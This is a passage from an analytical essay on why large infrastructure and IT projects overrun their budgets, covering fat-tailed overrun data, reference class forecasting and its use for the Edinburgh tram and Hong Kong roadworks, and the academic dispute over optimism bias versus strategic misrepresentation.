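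As the researchers added other types of projects, they found much larger differences in overruns than those between railways and roads. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* gives average overruns of 238% for nuclear waste storage, 159% for the Olympic Games and 120% for nuclear power plants. The newest figures, in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), cover 11,011 projects of 23 types. Overruns measured from the final investment decision range from 233% for nuclear waste storage to 1% for solar farms.

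*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* links low overruns to modularity, which means building a project from many copies of the same part. A crew that installs thousands of identical solar panels gets a lot of practice, while a crew building a nuclear waste store may never build another. This explanation is plausible, but the paper has no measure of modularity for 19 of the 23 project types and groups them as "other". The comparison therefore can't separate modularity from other differences, such as how long the projects take to build.

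The ranking itself has some independent support. Boston University describes a study by Sovacool that used a different dataset of energy projects and also found that wind and solar power carried less risk of overruns and delays.

Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner brought the database to a wide audience in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review in strategy+business, summarizes the book's data, which cover more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. The average cost overrun is 62%, and 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both. Like the 28% average reported in 2002, the 62% depends on the mix of projects, and it would be far too high for a solar farm and far too low for a nuclear power plant.

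### Fat tails

Averages like these would be more useful if overruns followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which most values lie near the average and extreme ones are too rare to affect it much. Adult height is roughly normal, so one very tall newcomer hardly changes a village's average height. Wealth has a fat tail, so one billionaire newcomer can multiply the village's average wealth without making anyone else there richer.

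The clearest example in the database comes from IT. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) compared the estimated and actual costs of 4,677 projects, mostly from US government agencies and from companies that agreed to share their records. The median project cost almost exactly its estimate, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. Nearly all of that overrun came from a small group of projects. About 11% cost more than twice their estimate, and the worst cost 280 times its estimate.

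The worst case was a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost about $425,000. An average of percentages gives it as much weight as a system for a whole government department, so the 80% average is a poor guide to how much money was lost. Still, huge overruns seem to have happened on larger jobs too, since the largest estimate in the data was $594 million and the largest final cost was $8.7 billion.

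Among the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns roughly follow a power law. If x is the actual cost divided by the estimate, the share of these projects that cost more than x times their estimate is about

(x / 2)^(−1.3)

For x = 4 this is 0.41. So about 41% of the projects that doubled in cost also quadrupled, and about 41% of those reached eight times their estimate. Under a bell curve, this share would shrink quickly with each further doubling. The formula also implies that projects that at least doubled in cost came to nearly nine times their estimate on average. For the most extreme projects, the real tail is even fatter than the formula's.

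A power law with this exponent has an average but no defined variance (the square of the standard deviation). In practice, the measured spread keeps jumping as new projects are added, because sooner or later one of them is worse than any before it.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues suggest that the tail is fat because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so that a fault in one can force changes in many others. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a similar pattern, but this doesn't show that the real projects went wrong this way.

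The following table shows how much of the risk is in the tail for three types of project. The figures for the Games come from the individual overruns listed in *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026). The average for IT comes from the 2022 study, and the shares and tail averages for IT and nuclear power come from *How Big Things Get Done*.

| Project type | Average overrun | Projects over 50% | Average overrun of those projects |
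|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 159% | 78% | 199% |
| Nuclear power plants | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| IT projects | 80% | 18% | 447% |

Large overruns are normal for the Olympics and fairly unusual for IT projects, but when an IT project does have one, it is on average more than twice as large as a large Olympic overrun.

An average far above the median is another sign of a fat tail. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian dam, gives an average overrun of 96% for hydroelectric dams but a median of 32%. A technical annex from the UK's National Infrastructure Commission gives an average of 95% and a median of 47% for 128 nuclear reactors of the most common type. Of those reactors, 97% went over budget, so their overruns have a fat tail and the typical estimate was also much too low.

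When a few projects cost many times more than the rest, an average overrun doesn't by itself show that the forecasters were biased. The IT estimates were typically for the "most likely" cost, which in such cases is below the average cost, so even perfectly judged estimates would produce an average overrun. This is unlikely to explain the transport or reactor figures, because nearly all of those projects cost more than estimated.

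### Why the average makes a poor contingency

A contingency is money set aside on top of an estimate for costs that nobody can list in advance. Setting it at the average past overrun works badly when most projects stay near their budgets and a few run far over. Suppose a company has run ten projects with budgets of 10 million each. Nine came in on budget and the tenth cost 50 million, so the average overrun was 40%. If the company now adds 4 million to the budget of every new project, most of them won't need it, and another project like the tenth would still be 36 million short.

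The company could instead pool the ten contingencies into one fund of 40 million, exactly enough for one such disaster. But the next ten projects might include two disasters, or one that costs ten times its budget and needs 90 million. A fund like this is reliable only if it covers a very large number of projects or someone can top it up.

Short records also tend to make the risk look smaller than it is. If each project has an 11% chance of more than doubling in cost, as in the IT data, and the projects are independent, about a third of companies with ten past projects will never have seen it happen. Those companies would conclude from their own experience that a small contingency is enough.

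The Olympics show how much one extreme case can change an average. The 2026 list contains 23 Games from Grenoble 1968 to Paris 2024, though the figure for Paris is still an estimate. Leaving out Montreal 1976, which overran by 720%, reduces the average overrun from 159% to 134%. A contingency of 159% of the original budget would have covered the overruns at 16 of the 23 Games, but Montreal would still have been short by more than five times its original budget.

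Choosing only recent Games doesn't solve the problem. The seven Games from Sydney 2000 to London 2012 overran their budgets by 48% on average, and someone looking at them in 2012 might have concluded that organizers had learned to control costs. The next six overran by about 170% on average.

### When costs and benefits are both wrong

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, examined how such errors affect the benefit-cost ratio, which governments use to decide whether a project is worth building. The ratio is the expected benefits divided by the expected costs, so a value above 1 means that the expected benefits are larger. Their data cover 2,062 public projects of eight types, with benefits measured in the first year of operation.

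Flyvbjerg's 2021 overview of biases gives the averages for the same projects. Dividing the cost figure by the benefit figure shows roughly how much too high the original ratio was:

| Project type | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefit ÷ estimate | Ratio too high by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 236% |
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 120% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 112% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 68% |
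| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 29% |

A railway with an estimated cost of 100 million and expected benefits of 140 million has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. If it performs like the average rail project, it will cost 140 million and deliver benefits of about 92 million, a ratio of 0.66, so the government would have approved a project that loses about a third of its cost.

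Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that benefit-cost ratios are typically 50% to 200% too high, depending on the type of project. The averages in the table suggest smaller overestimates for half of the types, including roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. The largest figure, for bus rapid transit, is based on cost data from six projects and benefit data from four. The average cost overrun for dams is 85% in the published text but 96% in the table.

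The last column is only approximate, because most of the cost and benefit figures come from different projects. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects have both, but Flyvbjerg and Bester reran their tests on those alone and got similar results. The two errors do occur together in the same projects. Flyvbjerg's 2005 paper mentions twelve urban railways with both kinds of data, and on average they cost 40% more and had 48% less traffic than estimated.

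Benefit estimates have a much thinner tail than cost estimates. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is 3 for a bell curve, 6.5 for the benefit data and 724 for the cost data. One likely reason is that traffic can't fall more than 100% below its forecast, while there is no limit to how much a project can cost.

Some projects bring in enough extra benefit to make up for an overrun. The Great Belt road bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than estimated, but its benefits were 90% higher than expected, and it made a profit. In about 80% of projects, however, the benefits did not make up for the overrun. The railway tunnel in the same crossing is one of these. According to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), it cost 120% more than estimated, and Denmark could pay for it only with revenue from the bridge.

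Flyvbjerg and Bester say that projects with a poor first year usually stay below their forecasts. They are replying to the reasonable objection that a new railway needs a few years to attract passengers, so its first year may be unrepresentative. Their example is the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. More than five years after it opened, it had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and it still hadn't reached that forecast after twenty years.

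Outsiders also relied on the planners' forecast for the Channel Tunnel. When its owner, Eurotunnel, sold shares to the public in 1987, it said in the prospectus that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Two hundred banks passed this on to investors. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half of what Eurotunnel had forecast. The banks hadn't drawn up the plan, but they didn't correct it. They may have believed the 10%, or they may have wanted the share sale to succeed. We can't tell which from a record of forecasts and final costs, and we also can't tell whether the planners of the other projects in the database believed their own forecasts.

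## 2004 to 2026: reference class forecasting in public projects

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate by adding a percentage based on the overruns of similar past projects. A government with records of those overruns can use the method without knowing whether its planners believe their own estimates. Britain adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. Denmark later made it compulsory for large roads and railways, and Hong Kong tested it on roadworks.

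### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar finished projects.
2. Work out how the overruns in that class are distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution, and add the matching percentage (the uplift) to its estimate.

In the third step, forecasters usually assume that the new project is no better or worse than the others, so they only have to choose how much risk of an overrun to accept. Suppose ten similar projects overran by 0, 5, 10, 20, 25, 35, 45, 60, 90 and 200%. Half overran by 25% or less, so the P50 uplift is 25%. Eight of the ten overran by 60% or less, so the P80 uplift is 60%. A new project estimated at 100 million would get a budget of 125 million at P50 or 160 million at P80.

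The average overrun is 49%, almost twice the P50 uplift, because one project tripled in cost. Without that project, the average would be 32%.

This gap matters to a ministry that pays for many projects. Flyvbjerg recommends P50 for investors with large portfolios, because savings on some projects can cover overruns on others, and P80 or higher for a single project with no access to more money. But if the ministry built ten projects like these at 100 million each, the P50 uplifts would add 250 million to the budget, while the overruns would total 490 million. To break even, the ministry would have to budget for the average overrun, not the median. The gap can also be large in real data. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the for York Place to Newhaven Project*, an undated briefing note for Edinburgh's council, gives a P50 uplift of 17% for extensions to light rail lines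 but an average overrun of 32%.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 formula, an uplift corrects for all of the planners' usual optimism if the new planners are as optimistic as the earlier ones. But every project in a class gets the same uplift, so the method can't show which of two railways has the worse estimate.

### The first British uplifts

In 2003 the British Treasury concluded that people appraising public projects tended to be too optimistic, and told them to adjust their estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport then commissioned uplifts from Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi. From August 2004, local authorities had to use these uplifts when they applied for money for transport projects.

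| Project type | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

To reduce the chance of an overrun to 10%, a road needed an uplift of 45% and a railway 68%.

These uplifts cover only construction costs. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, explains that there wasn't enough data to produce similar figures for delays or benefits. A benefit-cost ratio can therefore still be far too high after the correction. For the average rail project in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, it would be about 50% too high.

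### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case for Line 2, a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company called tie that was owned by the city council, had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Arup used the rail uplifts and estimated £357 million for P50 and £400 million for P80. It thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts are meant for the final decision to build and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

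Arup also found that tie seemed to have prepared its estimate rigorously, using a cost database and comparisons with other British light rail schemes. A reviewer who judged the estimate only by its method would probably have approved it. Arup could see that it was low because it knew how earlier estimates had turned out.

In December 2007 the council approved a different scheme with a budget of £545 million. Its first phase was a line from the airport to Newhaven, on the other side of the city centre. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25*, the line opened on 31 May 2014, almost three years late, and went only as far as York Place. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million. The inquiry, a public investigation that reported in 2023, put it at £835.7 million after adding items such as borrowing costs and compensation to businesses.

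The council never built Line 2 as a separate project, so this outcome is not a fair test of the 2004 forecast. The 2007 business case is a fairer starting point. It put the cost at £498 million, including just under £49 million for risk, or about £449 million without that allowance. The 2004 rail uplifts would have raised the £449 million to about £629 million at P50 and £705 million at P80.

Even the shortened line cost more than that, but part of the difference is inflation and borrowing, which the uplifts don't include. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52% after removing inflation, between the P50 and P80 uplifts for rail. They wrote this before the inquiry published its higher cost figure. A corrected budget would therefore have been much closer to the final cost than the one the council approved, but probably still too low for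 the whole line to Newhaven. One project can't show whether the probabilities were right, because even an accurate P80 budget is too small for one project in five.

The tram is better evidence of whether planners use the outside view when they have it. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21* describes how tie prepared a draft business case in 2005 using guidance from 2002, although its risk manager had read the 2004 guidance. tie classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", which required an uplift of 44%. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that the projects in that class were all roads.

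An uplift of 44% fitted within the money available. The 66% uplift for the correct class in the older guidance would not have fitted, nor would the 2004 uplift of 57% for rail. The risk manager told the inquiry that the larger allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

By 2007 tie had dropped the uplift. Its staff had listed the risks, judged how likely and costly each one was, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws outcomes at random many times to show the range of possible totals. They believed this process was so thorough that no optimism remained. The process produced the £49 million allowance (12% or 15% in different parts of the business case), which was supposed to be enough in 90% of cases. The 2004 rail uplift for the same level of confidence was 68%.

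A simulation like this is still an inside view, because its inputs are people's judgments about the project at hand. For example, tie allowed about £11.5 million for risk in moving the pipes and cables under the streets, but that work overran by about £50 million.

According to the inquiry, the tram project failed because tie did not carry out its own strategy, which was to finish the design before signing the main construction contract and to move the pipes and cables before construction began. Lord Hardie, who led the inquiry, recommended that business cases for future light rail projects allow for optimism bias, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations* (2023).

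### Hong Kong's roadworks

In 2012 the Hong Kong government commissioned a study of 25 finished roadworks projects, each of which had cost more than HK$100 million. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, calculated uplifts for three stages of approval:

| Stage | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
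| Government accepts the project in outline | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Government earmarks resources | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Legislature approves the money | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

By the last stage, the typical cost estimate was about right, but the projects still tended to finish late.

The researchers tested the cost uplifts for the first stage on 18 projects. For each project, they calculated the uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether these would have covered that project's overrun. The P50 uplift would have covered the overrun for 9 of the 18 projects, and the P80 uplift for 14. They concluded that the reference class is robust.

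But this test would give much the same result for any set of projects. The P50 uplift from 17 projects is their ninth-smallest overrun. It covers the left-out project if that project has one of the nine smallest overruns of the 18, and only then. So any 18 different overruns would give 9 out of 18, and the P80 result could hardly have been different either. A real test needs projects that finished after the researchers had set the uplifts.

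### How the corrected budgets turned out

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021, *European Journal of Transport and Infrastructure Research*) evaluated 39 British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that finished before 2019. It compared them with 50 earlier British projects from a Treasury review and 68 American transport projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation instead of reference classes.

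| | Average overrun | Stayed within budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, before the method | 38% | – | – |
| Britain, with the method | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| United States, without the method | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The British budgets worked as intended, unlike the American ones. The 62% is 24 of 39 projects, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the effect of the method. The earlier group contained several kinds of public project, whereas 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. The later budgets also include the uplift, so overruns would have shrunk even if nothing else had changed. Roads in the 2002 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues cost an average of 20.4% more than estimated. With a 15% uplift in their budgets, they would have averaged 4.7% over (1.204 / 1.15 ≈ 1.047),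 the same as the British roads in Park's study.

The British result is therefore about what we would expect if the estimates were as optimistic as before and only the budgets had grown. The uplift is meant to make budgets realistic, so this isn't a failure, but it gives no evidence that planners became better at estimating or that roads became cheaper to build.

The errors for individual projects were still large. Final costs ranged from 58% below budget to 176% above it, and the standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 27 in the United States. As in the experiments on students, removing most of the bias did not make individual forecasts accurate.

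Park's data also leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. Those early increases could be large, as they were for the Betuweroute.

### Comparisons with other methods

In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles about the method. It did better than conventional estimates in most of the comparisons they describe, but its performance depends on the stage of the project and on how similar the past projects are to the new one. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, reference classes gave the best forecasts before the design work, and statistical models such as regression did better once the design was detailed. In a test on one construction project, reference classes beat Monte Carlo simulation only when the past projects were similar enough.

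Some results are less favorable. Iceland's road authority had little reason to adopt the method because its estimates were already fairly accurate. A long-running case study of a large Danish public project found that the method did not improve the estimates. Another study found that using the method on 57 dams financed by the World Bank would have stopped some that lost money but also some worth building, and would not have improved economic results overall.

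Many of the favorable studies calculated what the method would have forecast for projects that had already finished. These tests can show that the uplifts fit the costs, but not how planners and builders behave when they know an estimate will get an uplift. Park's evidence from real budgets is therefore more useful, despite its limits.

### Choosing the reference class

Two people can apply the method correctly and get very different budgets because they chose different reference classes. For the Edinburgh tram, tie's choice between uplifts of 44%, 57% and 66% decided whether the project looked affordable. A promoter who wants approval has a reason to choose the class with the smallest overruns.

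Forecasters can use statistical tests instead of judgment to choose a reference class. For the extension of the Edinburgh tram to Newhaven, Oxford Global Projects, whose work Flyvbjerg supervised, started with 152 light rail projects from around the world. Overruns did not differ significantly by region, length of line or date, so the forecasters did not exclude projects on those grounds. Extensions had significantly smaller overruns than new lines, so the forecasters removed the new lines, which left 89 projects.

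The tests make the choice easier to check but don't fully settle it, because overruns vary so much that a real difference between regions or periods can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The difference in cost overruns between extensions and new lines was borderline (p = 0.05).

Choosing a reference class also involves a trade-off between similarity and sample size. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which classes that matched on more characteristics gave more accurate forecasts, but contained fewer projects and so were less reliable. Other researchers keep a wide class and give more weight to the most similar projects. In *The C-BA method*, Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues instead used an algorithm to sort 90 very large projects into groups with similar performance. A planner can then see which group a current project resembles, although this doesn't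 produce an exact forecast. People still have to decide which data to give the algorithm.

Cantarelli and colleagues recommend setting clear rules for which projects belong in a reference class and having a separate team apply the uplift. They also suggest an experiment in which different managers choose a class for the same project, to see how much their choices vary.

Planners can bring optimism back in the third step too, by arguing that their project is better than the others in its class. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that this kind of adjustment needs evidence, such as a team's documented record of beating the average, and that he had never seen an adjustment that proved justified. Yet Oxford Global Project suggested that the Newhaven extension might be less risky than its class, because its design was advanced and workers had already moved some of the pipes and cables. It did not quantify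 this or change the uplift.

### The Newhaven extension and High Speed 2

The tram extension is a more recent test of a corrected forecast than the original line. The planners set aside 26% of the base cost for risk, for a total budget of about £207 million. Oxford Global Projects calculated that 61% of past extensions would have stayed within a budget like this. The forecast also gave the extension a 50% chance of being finished by July 2023 and an 80% chance by November 2024.

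The extension opened in June 2023, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report at long last* (2023). British Trams Online's *Edinburgh Trams Inquiry report finally released* reports that it had no big cost overruns or major delays. This is weak evidence for the forecast, because the planners' own date was only about two months earlier than the corrected P50 date, and the opening fits both about equally well.

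Oxford Global Project compares the extension's budget with that of High Speed 2, the high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, which the government funded at about P67, meaning a 33% chance of an overrun. One project in three should exceed a P67 budget, so an overrun on High Speed 2 wouldn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. But a cost well above the P95 figure for its reference class would suggest that the forecasters had chosen the wrong class or that the original estimate was unusually optimistic.

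A fair comparison also has to use the same route and the same year's prices as the original budget. Otherwise, cutting part of a railway could hide an overrun, as stopping the Edinburgh tram line short at York Place partly did.

### Small samples and old data

Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider 20 to 30 past projects enough to start with, and the 2004 British guidance normally required at least ten. Uplifts based on so few projects are imprecise, particularly at P80 and above, where they depend on a few large overruns. The Hong Kong study lists the overruns of the 18 projects behind its first-stage uplifts. If we treat those projects as a random sample of similar projects, a 95% confidence interval for the P80 uplift of 44% runs from 29% to 68%.

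A single country may never have enough cases of rare projects such as nuclear power plants. Forecasters can add projects from abroad or use a wider class of projects. For example, nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposes comparing fusion plants with other equally new and complex projects.

Even a rough uplift can reveal a large error. If the 68% rail uplift, which leaves a 10% chance of overrun, were twice what it should be, the correct uplift of 34% would still be more than double tie's allowance for risk.

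Past projects can also become a poor guide when planners change how they make estimates. Hong Kong introduced a new way of estimating risk in 1993 and its forecasts improved, so the researchers excluded projects that started before then. In Britain, a transport official told Flyvbjerg's team in 2012 that the uplifts were too high compared with projects' actual costs. We would expect this if planners had started making more realistic estimates but still had to add an uplift based on older, more optimistic ones.

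One remedy is to update the figures, and the Edinburgh inquiry recommended that governments review their guidance at least every five years. But removing old projects shrinks the sample. Of the 23 Hong Kong projects with a first-stage cost estimate, only 18 remained in the test.

Some British guidance also made the uplift depend on the project's stage. From 2006, the uplift for rail was 66% at the earliest stage and 6% at the latest. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that 6% was too low, because the risk left in a large project is very rarely that small.

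### Whether a larger budget gets spent

Critics of the method worry that builders will spend the extra money because it is there. Flyvbjerg accepts that this can happen. If a railway could have cost 110 million but gets a budget of 157 million, its managers may agree to design changes they would otherwise have refused.

Projects don't always use up their budgets. Half the Hong Kong projects cost less than their first-stage budgets, and the median British project in Park's study cost about 5% less than budgeted. But we can't tell whether these projects would have cost less still with smaller budgets. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest studying this first in controlled experiments, such as classroom exercises.

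A government can also use the corrected figure when deciding whether to build, without giving the project all of that money. The Hong Kong researchers propose splitting the reserve so that the manager of a contract could approve spending up to 10% above the estimate, the project manager could approve another 10%, and a central fund would hold a further 20%. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh inquiry that the most efficient protection is a contract that rewards the builder for finishing within budget and makes the builder pay part of any overrun.

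These controls may matter even more if politicians refuse to pay the full uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that a compromise of 20 to 30% could be too small to prevent most overruns but large enough to weaken control of spending.

Planners can also defeat the method by lowering their estimates to offset the uplift. Suppose a city will approve a railway only if its corrected budget is at most 140 million, and the P50 uplift is 40%. A planner whose honest estimate is 120 million before the uplift can submit 100 million instead and get approval. The uplift can't correct for this, because it comes from past projects whose planners did not expect one. When the new projects finish, their larger overruns will raise the uplift for later projects, and planners may respond by lowering their estimates further.

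Flyvbjerg proposes independent review and penalties for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts. He expects planners who are honestly mistaken to welcome reference class forecasting, but sees little potential for it on its own where planners deliberately understate costs. Kahneman was more hopeful, and told Park that the method can also reduce deliberate bias if an independent agency checks the forecasts.

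## 2009 to 2026: the dispute over why projects overrun

Most researchers accept that early estimates for large public projects are too low on average, but they disagree about the reason. The dispute is mainly between four explanations:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Planners believe estimates that are too low | Estimates for rejected projects are too low as well |
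| Strategic misrepresentation | Planners understate costs to win approval | Planners' private estimates are higher than the published ones |
| Changes of scope | The government builds something larger than the planners priced | The estimate was about right for the original design |
| Selection | Governments approve the projects whose costs happen to look low | Estimates are right on average if we include the rejected projects |

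Under all four explanations, many projects would go over budget, so a long list of overruns can't show which explanation is right. Deciding between them requires the kind of evidence in the last column, most of which is hard to get.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) argue that honest optimism and deliberate understatement often occur together. They expect honest optimism where planners rarely get quick, clear feedback on similar work, and deliberate understatement where planners gain from a low estimate and someone else pays for the overrun.

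Weather forecasters get feedback every day and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts are nearly unbiased. Owners of small firms lose their own money if they are wrong, so their errors are probably honest. A third of these owners are certain they will succeed, although more than 80% of such firms fail. Computer game makers release many titles and should know how long one takes to make, but they keep announcing release dates they miss, to discourage people from buying a competitor's game.

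Many people involved in a large public project have a reason to understate its cost. A city that wants a tunnel competes with other cities for the state's money. The politicians who propose it face an election every four years or so, while a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening. Consultants want the city to hire them again. Builders can bid below their real costs if they expect to charge more for changes later.

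The most direct evidence of deception comes from interviews. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed people who had worked on British transport projects. One planner told them, "You will often as a planner know the real costs," and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Martin Wachs, who supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral work, had collected similar accounts in the United States in the 1980s. One planner there admitted to repeatedly lowering cost figures and raising passenger figures to satisfy a local politician, who later blamed the staff for the bad forecast.

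These interviews show that some planners knowingly understate costs, but not how many do or how much of the average overrun they cause. There is such an estimate for one building, the Sydney Opera House. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said that the published budget was a political one, about an eighth of the real budget. If he was right, the real budget was about $56 million. The final cost exceeded the published budget by $95 million, of which $49 million would be deliberate understatement and $46 million a real overrun, ignoring inflation. But Utzon's father took the blame for the overrun, so his family had a reason to attribute it to politicians.

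Flyvbjerg and colleagues also compare railways with roads. Cost overruns are about twice as large on railways, which typically compete for grants from a national budget, while road agencies receive a sum to divide among their own projects. In a study of the stated causes of wrong traffic forecasts for 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main cause for 25% of the railways and none of the roads. This supports the idea that competition for grants encourages deception, but the study covers traffic forecasts, not costs, and the main stated causes were different for three quarters of the railways.

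Flyvbjerg and colleagues' best evidence for honest error comes from chemical plants. The Rand Corporation studied 44 plants that used new processes and belonged to firms such as 3M and Texaco, and found that the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. Forecasts for ordinary plants are more accurate, although the same companies own them and have similar incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because companies build ordinary plants more often.

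### Changes of scope and early baselines

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject the conclusion that planners deceive themselves or others. They attribute overruns mainly to changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. They also argue that researchers should measure overruns against the budget set when the contract is signed, because the design is still incomplete when a government decides to build.

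If a city plans a school for 500 pupils and then decides to build one for 800, the higher bill doesn't show that the original estimate was wrong. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, a 2026 review by Andalib and Mills, describes a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns. The projects' costs rose by an average of about 350% before construction and about 45% during it. One project began as an upgrade of an old ski jump and ended as two new hills and a large arena.

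The Norwegian cases support the scope explanation, but they also suggest that a change of scope can be a cost that promoters left out on purpose. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the changes needed to the surrounding roads. The government later paid for these as a separate project, which cost more than the opera house. In about half of the 12 cases the project had strong local promoters, and the people who would benefit often understated the cost when someone else was paying.

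Love, Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto continue the criticism in later papers. According to Andalib and Mills, the three deny that bias and misrepresentation are the only root causes of overruns, and argue that the evidence for these two causes is limited because such claims are hard to substantiate.

Much of the evidence for the technical explanations is also weak. Andalib and Mills reviewed 108 studies of cost overruns and found that 66 relied mainly on asking people to rate possible causes. A builder who is asked why a project went over budget may well prefer to blame the client's changes. The causes also overlap, since a poor early design can lead to later changes of scope, and a survey that ranks them separately doesn't show which came first.

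### The reply by Flyvbjerg and colleagues

Fourteen researchers, led by Flyvbjerg, replied in the same journal later in 2018. The exchange was unusually hostile. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had compared their opponents to Machiavelli, and Flyvbjerg's group accused them of statistical ineptitude.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that the 2002 study needed 383 projects instead of 258 to be representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the size of a large population hardly affects how big a sample must be. They are right that 258 is enough. If the projects were a random sample, the share with overruns would be 86%, give or take about four percentage points. But the projects were not a random sample, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted this and repeated their argument that the missing projects probably had worse overruns.

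Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also argued that earlier researchers had done larger studies, and named five studies of highways in American states. Three of them did not exist in 2002, and a fourth covered 106 projects, not 817. The average project in each of the five cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in the 2002 study, and two of the five had deliberately picked projects with overruns.

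Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also rejected the claim that nine in ten transport projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that 55 of 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own papers went over budget, even when measured from the contract. They also make a persuasive case against a report from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found overruns in only 34% of 542 projects. The institute's researchers had removed the 56 projects with the largest overruns from that dataset. Of the 51 projects whose figures the researchers collected themselves, 65% went over budget. The frequency of overruns is still disputed, however. In *Cost Overruns of Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2021), Odeck and Welde reject the finding that overruns are more common than underruns.

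Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they never claimed that the decision to build was the right baseline for every purpose, so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that scope changes, bad weather and difficult ground raise costs, but they consider the root cause to be planners' underestimation of these problems, whether honest or deliberate. Planners know that such problems occur and still allow too little for them, project after project.

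This answer is good for recurring problems. A planner who has seen difficult ground delay five tunnels should allow for it in the sixth. The answer is less convincing when a government chooses a larger project because it wants the extra benefits. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because any cost that planners left out can count as evidence of bias. It would be fairer to price the original design at the final cost of labor and materials, and treat only the remaining difference as an estimating error.

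Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui think that estimates improve as more information becomes available. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that there is no proof of this and that simpler forecasts are generally more accurate. Yet in the same paper they write that estimates typically become more accurate as a project nears completion. The two statements are compatible if the first is about adding detail to a forecast and the second is about learning new facts, such as the condition of the ground. But anyone who draws that distinction accepts much of what Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had claimed.

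Finally, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low. When they tested this on the 258 projects, they found that random errors had less than a one in a thousand chance of producing such a lopsided result. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't rule out honest, unbiased errors, because governments had chosen which projects to build.

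### How unbiased estimates can lead to overruns

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show that overruns will appear even if every estimate is unbiased, as long as a lower estimate makes approval more likely.

Suppose a ministry is considering ten projects that would each cost 100 million, though nobody knows this. The cost estimates are right on average but vary, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 million. The ministry builds the project with the lowest estimate.

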